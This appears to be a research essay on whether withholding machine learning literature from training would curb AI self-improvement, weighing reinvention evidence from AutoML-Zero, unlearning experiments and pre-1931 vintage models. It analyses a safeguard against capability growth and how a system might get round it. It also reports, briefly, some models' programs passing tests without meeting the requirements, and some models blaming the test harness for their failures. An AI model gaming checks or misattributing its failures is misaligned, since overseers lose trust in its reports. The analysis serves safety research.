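A model could also recover a withheld technique without anyone returning the data, by inventing it again. The person who proposed the filter in 2023 conceded that a very capable system might infer what was missing. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General research skill survives when a developer withholds machine learning literature.
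2. A system can test machine learning ideas cheaply by running code.
3. Many of the ideas are simple.
4. Therefore, a system that makes enough attempts will find them again.

### Assuming the skill in question

Rediscovering a technique is research. A system has to pick a problem worth solving, think of a change, test it fairly, and tell a real improvement from a lucky run. The argument assumes that a model without the literature can do all this, so it can't show that the model can. Anyone who thinks withholding removes research skill will reject that assumption.

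A system that could reinvent a decade of withheld techniques unaided could presumably invent new ones too. Withholding the literature would then fail to limit self-improvement even if the system never rediscovered the old techniques, so whether it would rediscover them matters less. The only open question would be how long it had to work without them.

A less circular argument needs evidence from people who invented a technique without having seen it, or from simple search programs with hardly any research skill to lose.

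### Inventing the same thing twice

The best-known case is backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every weight in a neural network. Someone could estimate each gradient by nudging one weight up and down and measuring the loss both times, but a model with a billion weights would need two billion measurements. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer to get all the gradients in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as making a prediction.

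*Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a 2014 overview, traces backpropagation to work by Kelley and Bryson around 1960. Dreyfus simplified the derivation in 1962, and Linnainmaa described the general method in a 1970 master's thesis that didn't mention neural networks. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), machine learning researchers, including Parker in 1985, then reinvented it several times before Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) describes automatic differentiation, the wider family of methods that includes backpropagation, as perhaps one of the most rediscovered ideas in science.

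This history supports the premise that many of the ideas are simple, since backpropagation's main ingredient is centuries-old calculus. A filter also might not remove backpropagation, because control theorists use the same calculation under the name "adjoint" and oceanographers apply it to simulations of fluids, so a model could learn it from their papers. But about 25 years passed between the early versions and the method's fame in machine learning, so seeing that the calculation was worth doing for neural networks was apparently harder than the calculation itself.

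Two groups invented the same technique at nearly the same time in 2016. Their problem was that a network learns from gradients, and a random choice from a list of options has no useful gradient because the result jumps from one option to another. Statisticians already had a way to make such a choice, called the Gumbel-Max trick. It adds a random number gᵢ, drawn from a particular distribution, to the logarithm of each option's probability πᵢ and picks the option with the largest total. Both groups replaced the pick with a smooth blend:

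yᵢ = exp((ln πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Suppose the totals for three options are 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3. At a temperature τ of 1, the blend gives them weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. At 0.1, the weights are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00, which is almost a definite pick but still has a gradient.

*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) acknowledges that Maddison and colleagues discovered the distribution independently. Their paper, *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), appeared the same month. Both papers start from the Gumbel-Max trick and cite the same 2014 work on it, so both groups were one step away. The case shows that researchers who know a field well may soon find its next step. It is much weaker evidence about a system that has read none of the field and would have many steps to take.

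The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s is closer to that situation. An American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. Within about three years, they had produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. However, they had a full education in physics and knew that a bomb was possible.

### Search with almost no skill

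*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested how far a nearly blind search for learning algorithms could get. It represented each algorithm as a short program with three parts: one set up the memory, one made predictions, and one adjusted the memory after each training example, using the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

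The search began with a population of empty programs. At each step, a computer picked a few programs at random and copied the one that scored best on some small tasks. It usually made a random change to the copy, and it discarded the oldest program in the population. A change might add or delete an instruction, scramble one of the three parts, or alter one input to an instruction.

Even for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, only about one random program in ten million matched the standard method. Real and colleagues had made the search easier by fixing the programs' lengths and allowing only the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random guessing on this problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

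The search found backpropagation only after Real and colleagues had narrowed the options further. They allowed only the operations that a two-layer neural network uses and generated the data with one such network. When the search had a single task, it copied that network's weights into the program. With many tasks that each needed different weights, copying no longer worked, and the search evolved code that learned the weights by backpropagation.

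Real and colleagues then allowed many more operations and used small image-classification tasks. Each search ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, or 1.2 million core-hours, enough to try roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs at the speeds they report. In 13 of 20 searches, the resulting algorithm did better on new tasks than a two-layer network designed by hand. The best algorithm reached 84.06 percent accuracy in the final test, against 82.22 percent for the two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, scaled its gradients to a fixed length, and combined weights from different points in training. All three steps were close to known techniques.

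Other searches started from a working neural network and found techniques that suited their conditions. When training had to be fast, all 30 searches evolved a learning rate that shrank over time, which is a standard method. Only 3 of 30 did so when the programs had more time to train. Evidently, a technique can emerge without a researcher thinking of it if the task rewards it strongly enough.

Human design still limited the results. The search could not discover convolution or batch normalization, both important in image recognition, because its programs had no way to express them. Real and colleagues also chose the tasks, the score and the three-part structure, and had to work out afterward what the evolved code did. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people usually give a predictive AI system its problem, data representation and measure of success. He also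 describes BACON, an early program that rediscovered forms of known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios and products in data. Someone who gives such a program the planets' distances and orbital periods has already decided which quantities to compare.

These searches therefore only partly escape the circularity, because although the search process had almost no research skill, the people who set it up were skilled researchers who had read the literature.

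A more recent Google DeepMind project used far more machine learning knowledge in its design and got a much better algorithm. In *disco rl*, the web page for their *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe how they learned a reinforcement learning update rule, which turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. People normally write this rule as equations, but here a neural network called the meta-network produced it.

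The meta-network started with random weights, so its update rule was random at first. Many agents used the rule to learn, each in its own environment. Oh and colleagues then calculated how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, adjusted the network to improve that performance, and repeated the process. They learned one rule from 57 Atari games and used it to train agents in unfamiliar environments. They report that the discovered rules matched or outperformed the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks, and that more varied training environments produced stronger rules.

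The project needed hundreds of agents running in parallel and special software for the calculations, though the web page doesn't give the total compute. Its designers also had to supply the environments, the agents' basic structure, and a way to improve the meta-network using gradients. A system without machine learning literature would have to invent much of this before starting the search. The work is good evidence that automated search can improve on published algorithms, but weaker evidence that a system without that literature could do the same.

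*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) returns to evolving programs, but uses language models to propose new candidates. Each candidate is a complete update rule, so the search can't follow a gradient from one to the next and depends heavily on good proposals. A model trained on thousands of reinforcement learning papers will probably make sensible proposals far more often than random editing would. But when such a model proposes a known technique, it is hard to tell whether the model reinvented it or remembered it. The next step is to run the search with models that lack knowledge of these techniques.

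### How cheap and simple the ideas are

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is the most direct test of whether ideas take little compute to try. He listed 36 techniques used to pretrain the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated how much compute the original papers used. About half of the techniques would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s, a type of AI chip.

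The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took little computation. All the models in the original paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Barnett counts an H100 as doing 10¹⁵ per second, so a single chip could repeat the work in about 11 hours at full speed, or perhaps a day or two in practice. A quarter of the techniques took a negligible number of operations because they were mostly faster ways to do the same calculation. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

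These figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each technique relied on, and most of the later tests at large scale, so they are a lower bound on the computation researchers used. Among techniques that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations per technique also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, a typical new technique in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, or about 280,000 hours on one H100 at full speed. The premise that ideas take little computation to test fits many older techniques but may not fit the newest ones.

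Some techniques are simple. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) used automated search to look for new activation functions, the formulas that determine how each unit in a network responds to its input. The search found Swish, f(x) = x · sigmoid(βx), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Replacing the standard formula with Swish takes one line of code. As *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) points out, Elfwing and colleagues had already introduced Swish with β set to 1, so the search found a technique that people had found separately.

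The simple techniques may also contribute relatively little to progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Changes to the activation function made only a small difference, and most components improved efficiency less than twofold. A system that rediscovered only one-line changes would recover many published techniques but perhaps only a small share of the progress.

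### An illustrative cost model

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how quickly rediscovery gets harder when ideas depend on one another. Suppose each attempt to find a useful technique takes 8 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and succeeds with probability p = 0.02. If the attempts are independent, the search takes an average of 1/p = 50 attempts, or 400 GPU-hours. Some searches take much longer, since the chance that all of the first 50 attempts fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent.

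Now suppose the system needs two changes. If each helps by itself, the system can find one, keep it, and look for the other, which takes 100 attempts and 800 GPU-hours on average. If the changes help only together, an attempt has to include both. The chance of success is then p², or 0.0004, so the search takes 2,500 attempts and 20,000 GPU-hours on average. With three changes, the average is 1,200 GPU-hours if the system can find them one at a time and a million if it can't.

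Working in steps saves the system so much because it can detect partial progress. Real and colleagues explain evolution's success the same way, saying that each small improvement gave it a better program to build on, whereas random search had to find the whole algorithm at once.

The table shows the average cost in GPU-hours if the system is worse or better at choosing what to try.

| Chance of finding each change | One change | Two changes, one at a time | Two changes that help only together |
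|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 800 | 20,000 |
| 0.04 | 200 | 400 | 5,000 |

Better judgment raises p. Doubling p halves the GPU-hours needed for a single change and cuts those needed for a joint change to a quarter. More GPUs don't reduce the total GPU-hours, but they shorten the wait. A hundred GPUs would take a little over eight days to run 20,000 GPU-hours, and a thousand would take 20 hours. This only works for attempts that can run in parallel, because a system that builds on each result has to wait for it.

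The same circularity affects the choice of p. Judging which ideas are promising depends heavily on experience in the field, so withholding the literature might lower p itself. If p fell from 0.02 to 0.002, a joint change would take a hundred times as many attempts. Anyone who says rediscovery would be quick is assuming that p stays fairly high, and the only way to check is to measure p in models that lack the techniques.

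How often real techniques depend on one another is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues predicted a 21.7-fold improvement by multiplying the gains from the individual components they tested, but they measured only a 7.9-fold improvement from all of them together. Components that help only in combination could produce this shortfall. If two components make training four times as efficient only when used together, removing either one loses the whole gain, so multiplying the two losses gives 16 when the real gain is 4. Other kinds of interaction could produce the same pattern, so this is only a hint that some techniques would be hard to recover separately.

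### Ideas that work only at scale

The cost model assumes that an 8-hour experiment can show whether an idea works. For the transformer, a small experiment would have shown that it was better than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, but not how much better. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both, with transformers of up to about 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers estimate that the gap was about 77 times at the training scale common in 2017.

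An idea might even make small models worse and large ones better. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but give no confirmed example. A system that kept only what worked in small tests would discard such an idea. If each attempt took 10,000 GPU-hours instead of 8, finding a single change to the model would take an average of 500,000 GPU-hours instead of 400.

Small experiments have misled people who knew the literature well. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. It recommended too little text, partly because they had derived it from small models. Hoffmann and colleagues published a better rule in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction increased efficiency 3.7-fold at 2023 scale, assuming that developers had been following the earlier rule.

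A good idea can also fail because the settings are wrong. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training method, was inherently worse for transformers than the more elaborate Adam. Later work found that the gap nearly disappears with the right settings. A system that tried SGD once, with the wrong settings, would have rejected it. In the cost model, p therefore has to cover both thinking of the change and testing it well enough to notice that it works.

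### Failures nobody recorded and a moving frontier

Researchers seldom publish their failures, so nobody knows how many preceded each success. This gap in Barnett's estimates directly affects the rediscovery argument. If researchers typically made 500 attempts for every technique they published, p would be nearer 0.002 than 0.02, and the few resources that past successes required would be a poor guide to the resources needed to repeat them.

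Withholding the literature removes recorded failures, such as the weaker variants that many papers compare with their main result. A system without those records would use some of its attempts on ideas that other people had already ruled out. Withholding makes no difference to failures that nobody wrote down, because a model trained on the literature doesn't have them either.

While a deprived system is catching up, other researchers keep finding new techniques. Suppose it starts B techniques behind, rediscovers s of them a month, and the rest of the field adds r a month. If s is greater than r, it catches up after

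B / (s − r) months

A system that has 36 techniques to recover and rediscovers 3 a month would catch up in 12 months if the field produced nothing new, but in 18 months if the field added 1 technique a month. At that rate of new work, a system that rediscovered only 1 a month would never catch up. The later techniques would probably also take longer to recover, because the experiments behind them are more expensive.

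This calculation assumes that the system has to find the same techniques as everyone else, but it may not have to. The update rules discovered by Oh and colleagues differ from published algorithms but are competitive with the best of them. A system working from different starting points might match the field's performance without finding many of its results. That would shorten the delay, but it would take more originality than rediscovering known techniques.

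## Tests of reinvention in models that lack the knowledge

The time needed to rediscover withheld techniques depends mostly on p, the chance that a single attempt finds one. Nobody can measure p for a known technique in a model that remembers it, because remembering looks the same as inventing. To get around this, researchers have tried making a trained model forget a result and then asking for it, or training a model only on text written before the result existed. None of the experiments so far targets machine learning techniques, but they test reinvention more directly than the history of science or automated algorithm search can.

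The results are easy to misread because they concern three different abilities. Suppose one name fills more than half of a long list of votes, and a program has to find that name quickly without keeping a tally for every name. The majority vote algorithm keeps just one name and a counter. It adds one to the counter when the next vote matches the name and subtracts one when it doesn't. Whenever the counter is at zero, it switches to the next name on the list. For the votes A, B, A, A, C, A, it ends with A. Each vote for someone else cancels at most one vote for the winner, so the algorithm always ends with the winner's name.

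If someone tells a model these steps, it only has to turn them into code, so it is using an idea. If it sees a few solved problems of this kind and then solves another, it is learning from examples. If it gets only the problem and a limit on running time, it has to invent the algorithm. A model trained without machine learning literature would have to invent techniques to recover them by itself, but if its developers could paste the papers into its prompt, it would only have to use the ideas in them.

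### Forgetting as a test of discovery

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using unlearning to test whether language models can discover anything. An ablation experiment removes one part of a system to see what it did. In Yang's version, the experimenter would remove a known result from a model, give the model basic axioms and tools, and check whether it could derive the result again. A proof checker or hidden program tests would verify the answer, so nobody would have to judge whether it looked convincing.

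Yang wants to remove a result's whole "forget-closure", because removing only its name and statement would leave too many clues. The forget-closure includes the result, its paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to it, and any longer chain of facts from which a model could piece it together. One pilot he suggests would use the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which searches a text for a phrase without going back over letters it has already read. Its forget-closure would include the code, every explanation of the algorithm, and the prerequisite ideas.

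Such a closure has no obvious endpoint. In mathematics, the axioms themselves entail the theorem, so removing everything that leads to it would leave the model nothing to work with. The experimenter has to choose how much to remove, and that choice largely determines how hard the test is. Withholding machine learning literature removes far more than the closure of one technique would, but it leaves the calculus and statistics that many techniques rest on.

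Yang's paper reports no experiments. He argues that a model's success after thorough removal of the relevant knowledge would be evidence of real generation, and that failure would expose a limit of current models. But failure could also result from the unlearning itself, which can damage a model's general ability as well as its memory. Yang does ask experimenters to check scores on unrelated tests, and the first large experiment of this kind shows why that check is needed.

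### Twenty forgotten algorithms

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 20 standard computer science algorithms. Two were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, and the third was Gemma 4 with 12 billion. Gemma and the "Thinking" version of Qwen3 reason at length before they answer, while the "Instruct" version answers more directly. For each algorithm, the researchers took a separate copy of each model and made it forget that algorithm.

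The researchers first taught the model to claim ignorance. They took questions about, for example, Dijkstra's algorithm, replaced the name with a random string, and recorded the original model's replies, most of which honestly said that it didn't recognize the term. Then they put the real name back and trained the model on about 3,000 of these exchanges.

The researchers then completed the training with reinforcement learning. The model gave 16 answers to each of several dozen questions about the algorithm, and another language model scored each answer 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. The researchers mixed ordinary mathematics and programming answers into this training to protect the model's other abilities. When they tested the models on new questions, on average 90 to 96 percent of the answers showed no knowledge of the algorithm.

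Each model then got a programming problem that called for the forgotten algorithm, a Python interpreter, and up to 20 rounds of work. A program passed only if it gave correct answers and ran about as fast as a reference version. After each failure, the same model acted as a checker and explained what had gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level and read the accepted programs, because some had passed the tests without meeting the requirements. One program for the majority vote problem picked 64 votes from the list and counted how often each name appeared.

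The model received no hint, a general hint about the approach, or a plain-language description of every step. The table shows the average success rate.

| Model | Before forgetting, no hint | After forgetting, no hint | After forgetting, general hint | After forgetting, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
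| Gemma 4 12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, the models recovered between 30 and 55 percent of the 20 algorithms at least once, and there were nine that no model ever recovered. When hints described every step, the models recovered between 80 and 100 percent. So they could still use the ideas when given them, and most of what they lost was the ability to come up with the ideas unaided.

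Even the attempts without hints were easier than real invention. The problem specified how fast the program had to be, which implied that a fast enough algorithm existed. The model also lacked only one algorithm and still had its knowledge of the other 19 and of the rest of computer science.

### Why some algorithms came back

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one starting point to all the others. Suppose we start at point 1, which has a road of length 10 to point 2 and a road of length 5 to point 3. The algorithm finalizes the distance to the nearest point, 3, and checks whether going through it shortens any other route. The road from 3 to 2 has length 2, so the shortest known distance to point 2 falls from 10 to 7. The algorithm then repeats this with the nearest remaining point.

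Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered the forgotten algorithm in 55.5 percent of attempts without hints. In one successful attempt, it first submitted a program that treated every road as having length 1. It then tried Bellman–Ford, an older and slower method it still remembered, but ran out of time. In the fourth round, it thought of scanning the unsettled points for the nearest one, and the program passed. In a failed attempt, it kept returning to Bellman–Ford and finally suggested that the problem's speed requirement was a mistake. It had considered taking the points in order of distance but dismissed the idea as belonging to Prim's algorithm, which is closely related to the forgotten one.

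Strassen's algorithm multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A program can multiply two square matrices by splitting each into quarters and multiplying the quarters, which takes eight products with the obvious method. Strassen's algorithm takes seven, by multiplying sums and differences of quarters, such as (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂), and combining the results. The program computes each smaller product the same way, so doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the number of small products by seven instead of eight. After five doublings, Strassen's algorithm needs about half as many small products as the obvious method.

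After unlearning, no model recovered Strassen's algorithm without hints. The general hint was to work with quarters of the matrices and look for a way to use fewer than eight products, but all 384 attempts with it also failed. Comparing results before and after unlearning is fair only for Gemma, since neither version of Qwen3 had solved the problem without hints even before unlearning. The table therefore gives Gemma's results for four of the algorithms.

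| Algorithm | Before forgetting, no hint | After forgetting, no hint | After forgetting, general hint | After forgetting, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 52.3% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Majority vote | 95.3% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 87.5% |
| KMP | 89.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |
| Strassen | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The difference between Dijkstra and Strassen fits the prediction that techniques are harder to find when they help only together than when each helps separately. A model can reach Dijkstra's algorithm in stages, because slower methods already give correct routes and it only has to find a quicker way to choose the next point. Strassen's seven products are useful only as a set, so a model that has found four of them has no sign that it is getting close.

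Zhao and colleagues found that difficulty ratings from a competitive programming site predicted recovery fairly well. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low ratings, and none recovered any of the six with higher ones. The low-rated exception was the majority vote algorithm, which takes only a few lines of code. All three models succeeded in most of their attempts at it before unlearning, but none found it afterward without a hint. This weakens the premise that simple machine learning techniques would be easy to rediscover, because a technique that is simple to write down may still be very hard to think of.

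Letting the models try for longer didn't help much either. Without a checker, their reasoning got shorter after each failure, and some attributed the failures to the testing system. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5 percent of attempts without a checker, 30.1 percent when it checked itself, and 36.6 percent when a stronger model did the checking. But it recovered 50 percent of the algorithms in all three cases, so feedback made it more reliable on algorithms it could already find without helping it find others. Fresh attempts seemed to widen the range of algorithms found more than extra rounds did, possibly because a model rarely moved on from its first idea.

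### Blocking an algorithm's name

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact but stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. They collected the tokens the models used to begin the name, including misspellings and the names of related algorithms, and blocked the models from producing them. They blocked 42 tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm in the smaller Qwen model.

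The models solved fewer problems even though their weights were unchanged. The success rate fell from 80.7 to 57.9 percent for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 80.3 to 48.9 percent for Gemma 4 12B. Among the larger models, it fell from 93.8 to 75.9 percent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 98.6 to 77.8 percent for Gemma 4 31B. These are relative losses of 19 to 39 percent.

Some of this loss may have occurred because blocking the names also blocked tokens that a model might need for code or reasoning. The blocked tokens for Dijkstra's algorithm included single letters such as "D" and "F" and the beginnings of ordinary words. Across all the blocked sets, average scores fell by 3.7 percentage points on a programming test and 6.0 points on AIME25, a mathematics competition. But these drops are too small to explain the worst cases. With the name blocked, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate on Manacher's algorithm,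 which finds the longest palindrome in a text, fell from 94.5 to 18 percent.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely too much on memory and use the names as cues for recall. A programmer who thinks "this is a shortest-path problem, so use Dijkstra" does the same, and it usually works. But the result means that a high score on standard algorithms is poor evidence that a model could have devised them. With the names blocked, both larger models still solved every algorithm at least once, while the smaller ones never solved some of them, so larger models may depend less on any single cue.

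### Surviving traces and accidental damage

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to reinvent an algorithm. They reason that unlearning never removes everything, and that a model with traces of the algorithm should do better than one that had never learned it.

There are good reasons to suspect that traces of the algorithms remained after unlearning. Dijkstra's algorithm was the hardest to remove. When the unlearned models were asked about it, 72.1 percent of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers and 73.8 percent of Gemma's showed no knowledge of it, well below each model's average. Gemma also did better on Dijkstra after unlearning than before, which a gain in inventiveness can't explain. The original Gemma may have recalled a popular version of the algorithm that is too slow for the densely connected networks in the test, though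 this is a guess.

Prim's algorithm, which builds the shortest network connecting a set of points, also adds one point at a time and has the same difficulty rating as Dijkstra's. A model that has lost Prim's still has Dijkstra's, and vice versa, so each should be about as easy to reconstruct from the other. But no model recovered Prim's in more than 3.1 percent of attempts without hints. Leftover memory of Dijkstra's algorithm would explain much of the difference between the two recovery rates.

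Unlearning an algorithm can damage a model's general abilities, so the model does worse than one that never learned the algorithm. Gemma's average score on the math benchmark AIME25 fell from 82.2 to 68.0 percent after unlearning. The copy that had forgotten how to reverse the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a method used in data compression, scored 45.6 percent. It never recovered that algorithm without hints, and nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to the general damage.

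The success rate isn't really a bound. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that had never learned an algorithm would find it in 10 of 100 attempts. If traces of memory add 15 successes and damage removes 8, the experiment gives 17, which is too high. If the traces add only 3, it gives 5, which is too low.

The scoring during unlearning may have caused a more specific kind of damage. The judge's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm gave a score of 0 to any answer that correctly stated the algorithm's main step, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. Training therefore discouraged the model from deriving the algorithm as well as from recalling it. Zhao and colleagues kept the programming problems out of this training to limit the effect, and the models' success with detailed hints shows that they didn't avoid the algorithms altogether. But the training could still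 have made the models less likely to propose an algorithm themselves, even if they would follow one described to them.

The clearest evidence of a limit comes from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Unlearning lowered its AIME25 score by only about four points on average, but its success rate at reinventing KMP without hints fell from 100 percent to zero. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation, though unlearning may have trained it to avoid proposing the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues note that the proper solution is to train a model without the target knowledge from the start, which was too expensive for them.

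### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, avoids most of these problems because it has no later knowledge to remove. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The model would have many of the ideas it needed, including special relativity, Einstein's early ideas about gravity and the mathematics of curved space, but it would have to work out which ones to combine.

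In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. As an early test of how far such a model could go beyond its sources, they asked vintage models of several sizes to write programs in Python, which appeared about 60 years after the latest training text.

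The prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions, and the models had 100 tries at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which includes code. Their only correct programs were single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small edits to an example from the prompt. The best one decoded a message in which each letter had been shifted five places forward in the alphabet. The prompt contained the function that encodes such messages, and the model copied it and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

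Levine and colleagues think this edit suggests that the model understood inverse functions. It may have, but a model with 100 tries at each problem could also find a one-character change by luck. The scores rose slowly but steadily with the amount of training. This is evidence of learning from examples, but the models weren't asked to invent anything, because the prompt had already shown them Python.

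A vintage model is also weaker for reasons unrelated to the missing subjects. Software that reads scanned pages makes many errors, and in a controlled comparison, models trained on its raw output learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70 percent. When Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a twin trained on web text, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap in general test scores. Comparing only the unadjusted scores would therefore overstate the effect of the missing years.

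### Teaching a 1930 model to repair software

The Python prompts contained only a few examples, but *talkie-1930-coder*, by a developer known as ricdomolm, reports fine-tuning talkie on 100,000 records of AI agents reading code, running commands and editing files to repair software. The test was a version of SWE-bench Verified with 446 real software problems, each requiring a change to an existing program. In each of five runs, the model solved between 16 and 23 problems, an average of 4.48 percent.

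ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, gives the result for the twin trained on web text, after the same fine-tuning. It solved 31, 23 and 23 problems in three runs, an average of 5.75 percent. A model that had read almost nothing about computers before fine-tuning therefore solved more than three quarters as many problems as one that had read the modern web. The difference is only about six problems per run, and with so few runs it could be partly chance.

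This could mean that the repair records supplied nearly all of the skill, so that what each model had read beforehand hardly mattered, or that both models were too weak to reveal a difference. Earlier work by the same developer supports the second explanation. In *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025), a modern model with only 1.7 billion weights solved 18.6 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after training on 400,000 similar records, and one with 4 billion weights solved 26.8 percent. Those models had four times as many records, and the model they started from probably had much better pretraining. Good pretraining could therefore matter a great deal once a model is strong enough to benefit from it.

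The experiment is still the best evidence here that a model can learn a modern technical skill through fine-tuning when its pretraining data left out the subject. If a developer removed machine learning papers from pretraining but later fine-tuned the model on records of agents running machine learning experiments, the fine-tuning might restore much of what the filter removed. A model trained on such records learns from demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could learn by trial and error on scored tasks.

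### A physics model from before 1900

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 comes closer to the test Hassabis described, because it has to explain experiments that the physics of its time couldn't. It has 3.29 billion weights and learned from 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and conversations, and finally used reinforcement learning on problems about the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the glow of hot objects, and radioactive decay. In each problem, the model has to reason about why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for an experimental result.

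*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description published with one version of the model, gives a physics score of 0.58 and says a later version does best. It doesn't explain how answers are scored or what a perfect score would mean, so 0.58 could represent a few real insights or many vague answers that touch on the right subject. Hla also chose the point in training when the score peaked, which tends to make the score higher than it would be on new problems.

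The dates of the training text are a more serious problem. *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which describes the version that Hla used as the starting point for reinforcement learning, says that its physics texts run up to 1905. Max Planck explained the glow of hot objects in December 1900 by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. Rutherford and Soddy explained radioactive decay in 1902 as one element turning into another. The model may therefore have read the answers to two of its three kinds of problem. Hla seems to have recognized the risk, since mhla, in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes a separate series trained only on earlier text. (The name is that of Hla's account.)

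Later knowledge can also enter through fine-tuning. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written freely by modern language models. The chat version of talkie learned partly from ratings by one Claude model and conversations with another. This training can favor a modern way of thinking about a problem even if it includes no modern terms.

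Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several vintage models about historical events. By a lenient standard, GPT-1900 showed knowledge of only 0.2 percent of events after its cutoff, and talkie of 0.9 percent. However, by the same standard, GPT-1900 showed knowledge of only 13.5 percent of events before its cutoff, so its training data could have included many later events without the test revealing it. Talkie has better recall, and Levine and colleagues found that it recalled the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, both of which came after its cutoff.

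Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their vintage model to publications that a library had dated by the year the series began. A physics journal founded in 1880 could bring its 1920s volumes into the training data in the same way. A few leaked pages would barely affect a model's knowledge of history, but a single page on the discovery being tested could invalidate the test.

Even a version of GPT-1900 free of leaks would face an easier task than Hassabis's. The model is given the awkward experimental results and told that they conflict with accepted physics, whereas a physicist in 1900 first had to work out which of many odd results were important. The equivalent in machine learning would be to give a model a graph showing that a standard training method fails and ask for a better one. That would leave out much of the judgment involved in choosing a research question.

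### What small models show about larger ones

If a model with 4 billion weights can rebuild an algorithm after its knowledge of that algorithm has been thoroughly removed, a more capable model that knows equally little about it probably can too. Failure is much weaker evidence about larger models, because the small model may have lacked general ability that they have. In an extreme case, GPT-1900 scored 23.9 percent on the harder part of a school science test before fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing among four options, so there is no reason to expect it to reconstruct quantum theory.

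Reinvention depends on more than model size. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct are the same size, but after unlearning, the Thinking version, which reasons at length, succeeded without hints more than four times as often. It came close to Gemma, which is three times as large. Frontier models have had much more training in long reasoning than any of these, and Zhao and colleagues say their findings may not extend to larger models. Systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which combine language models with automated search, have found algorithms that beat the best human designs on selected tasks. However, their models had been trained on the relevant literature, so those results can't show how a model without that training would do.

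Testing a vintage model of frontier size may never be possible, because the amount of text from before 1931 is fixed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of this text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model might write longer programs from examples, but it would be much weaker than current research assistants.

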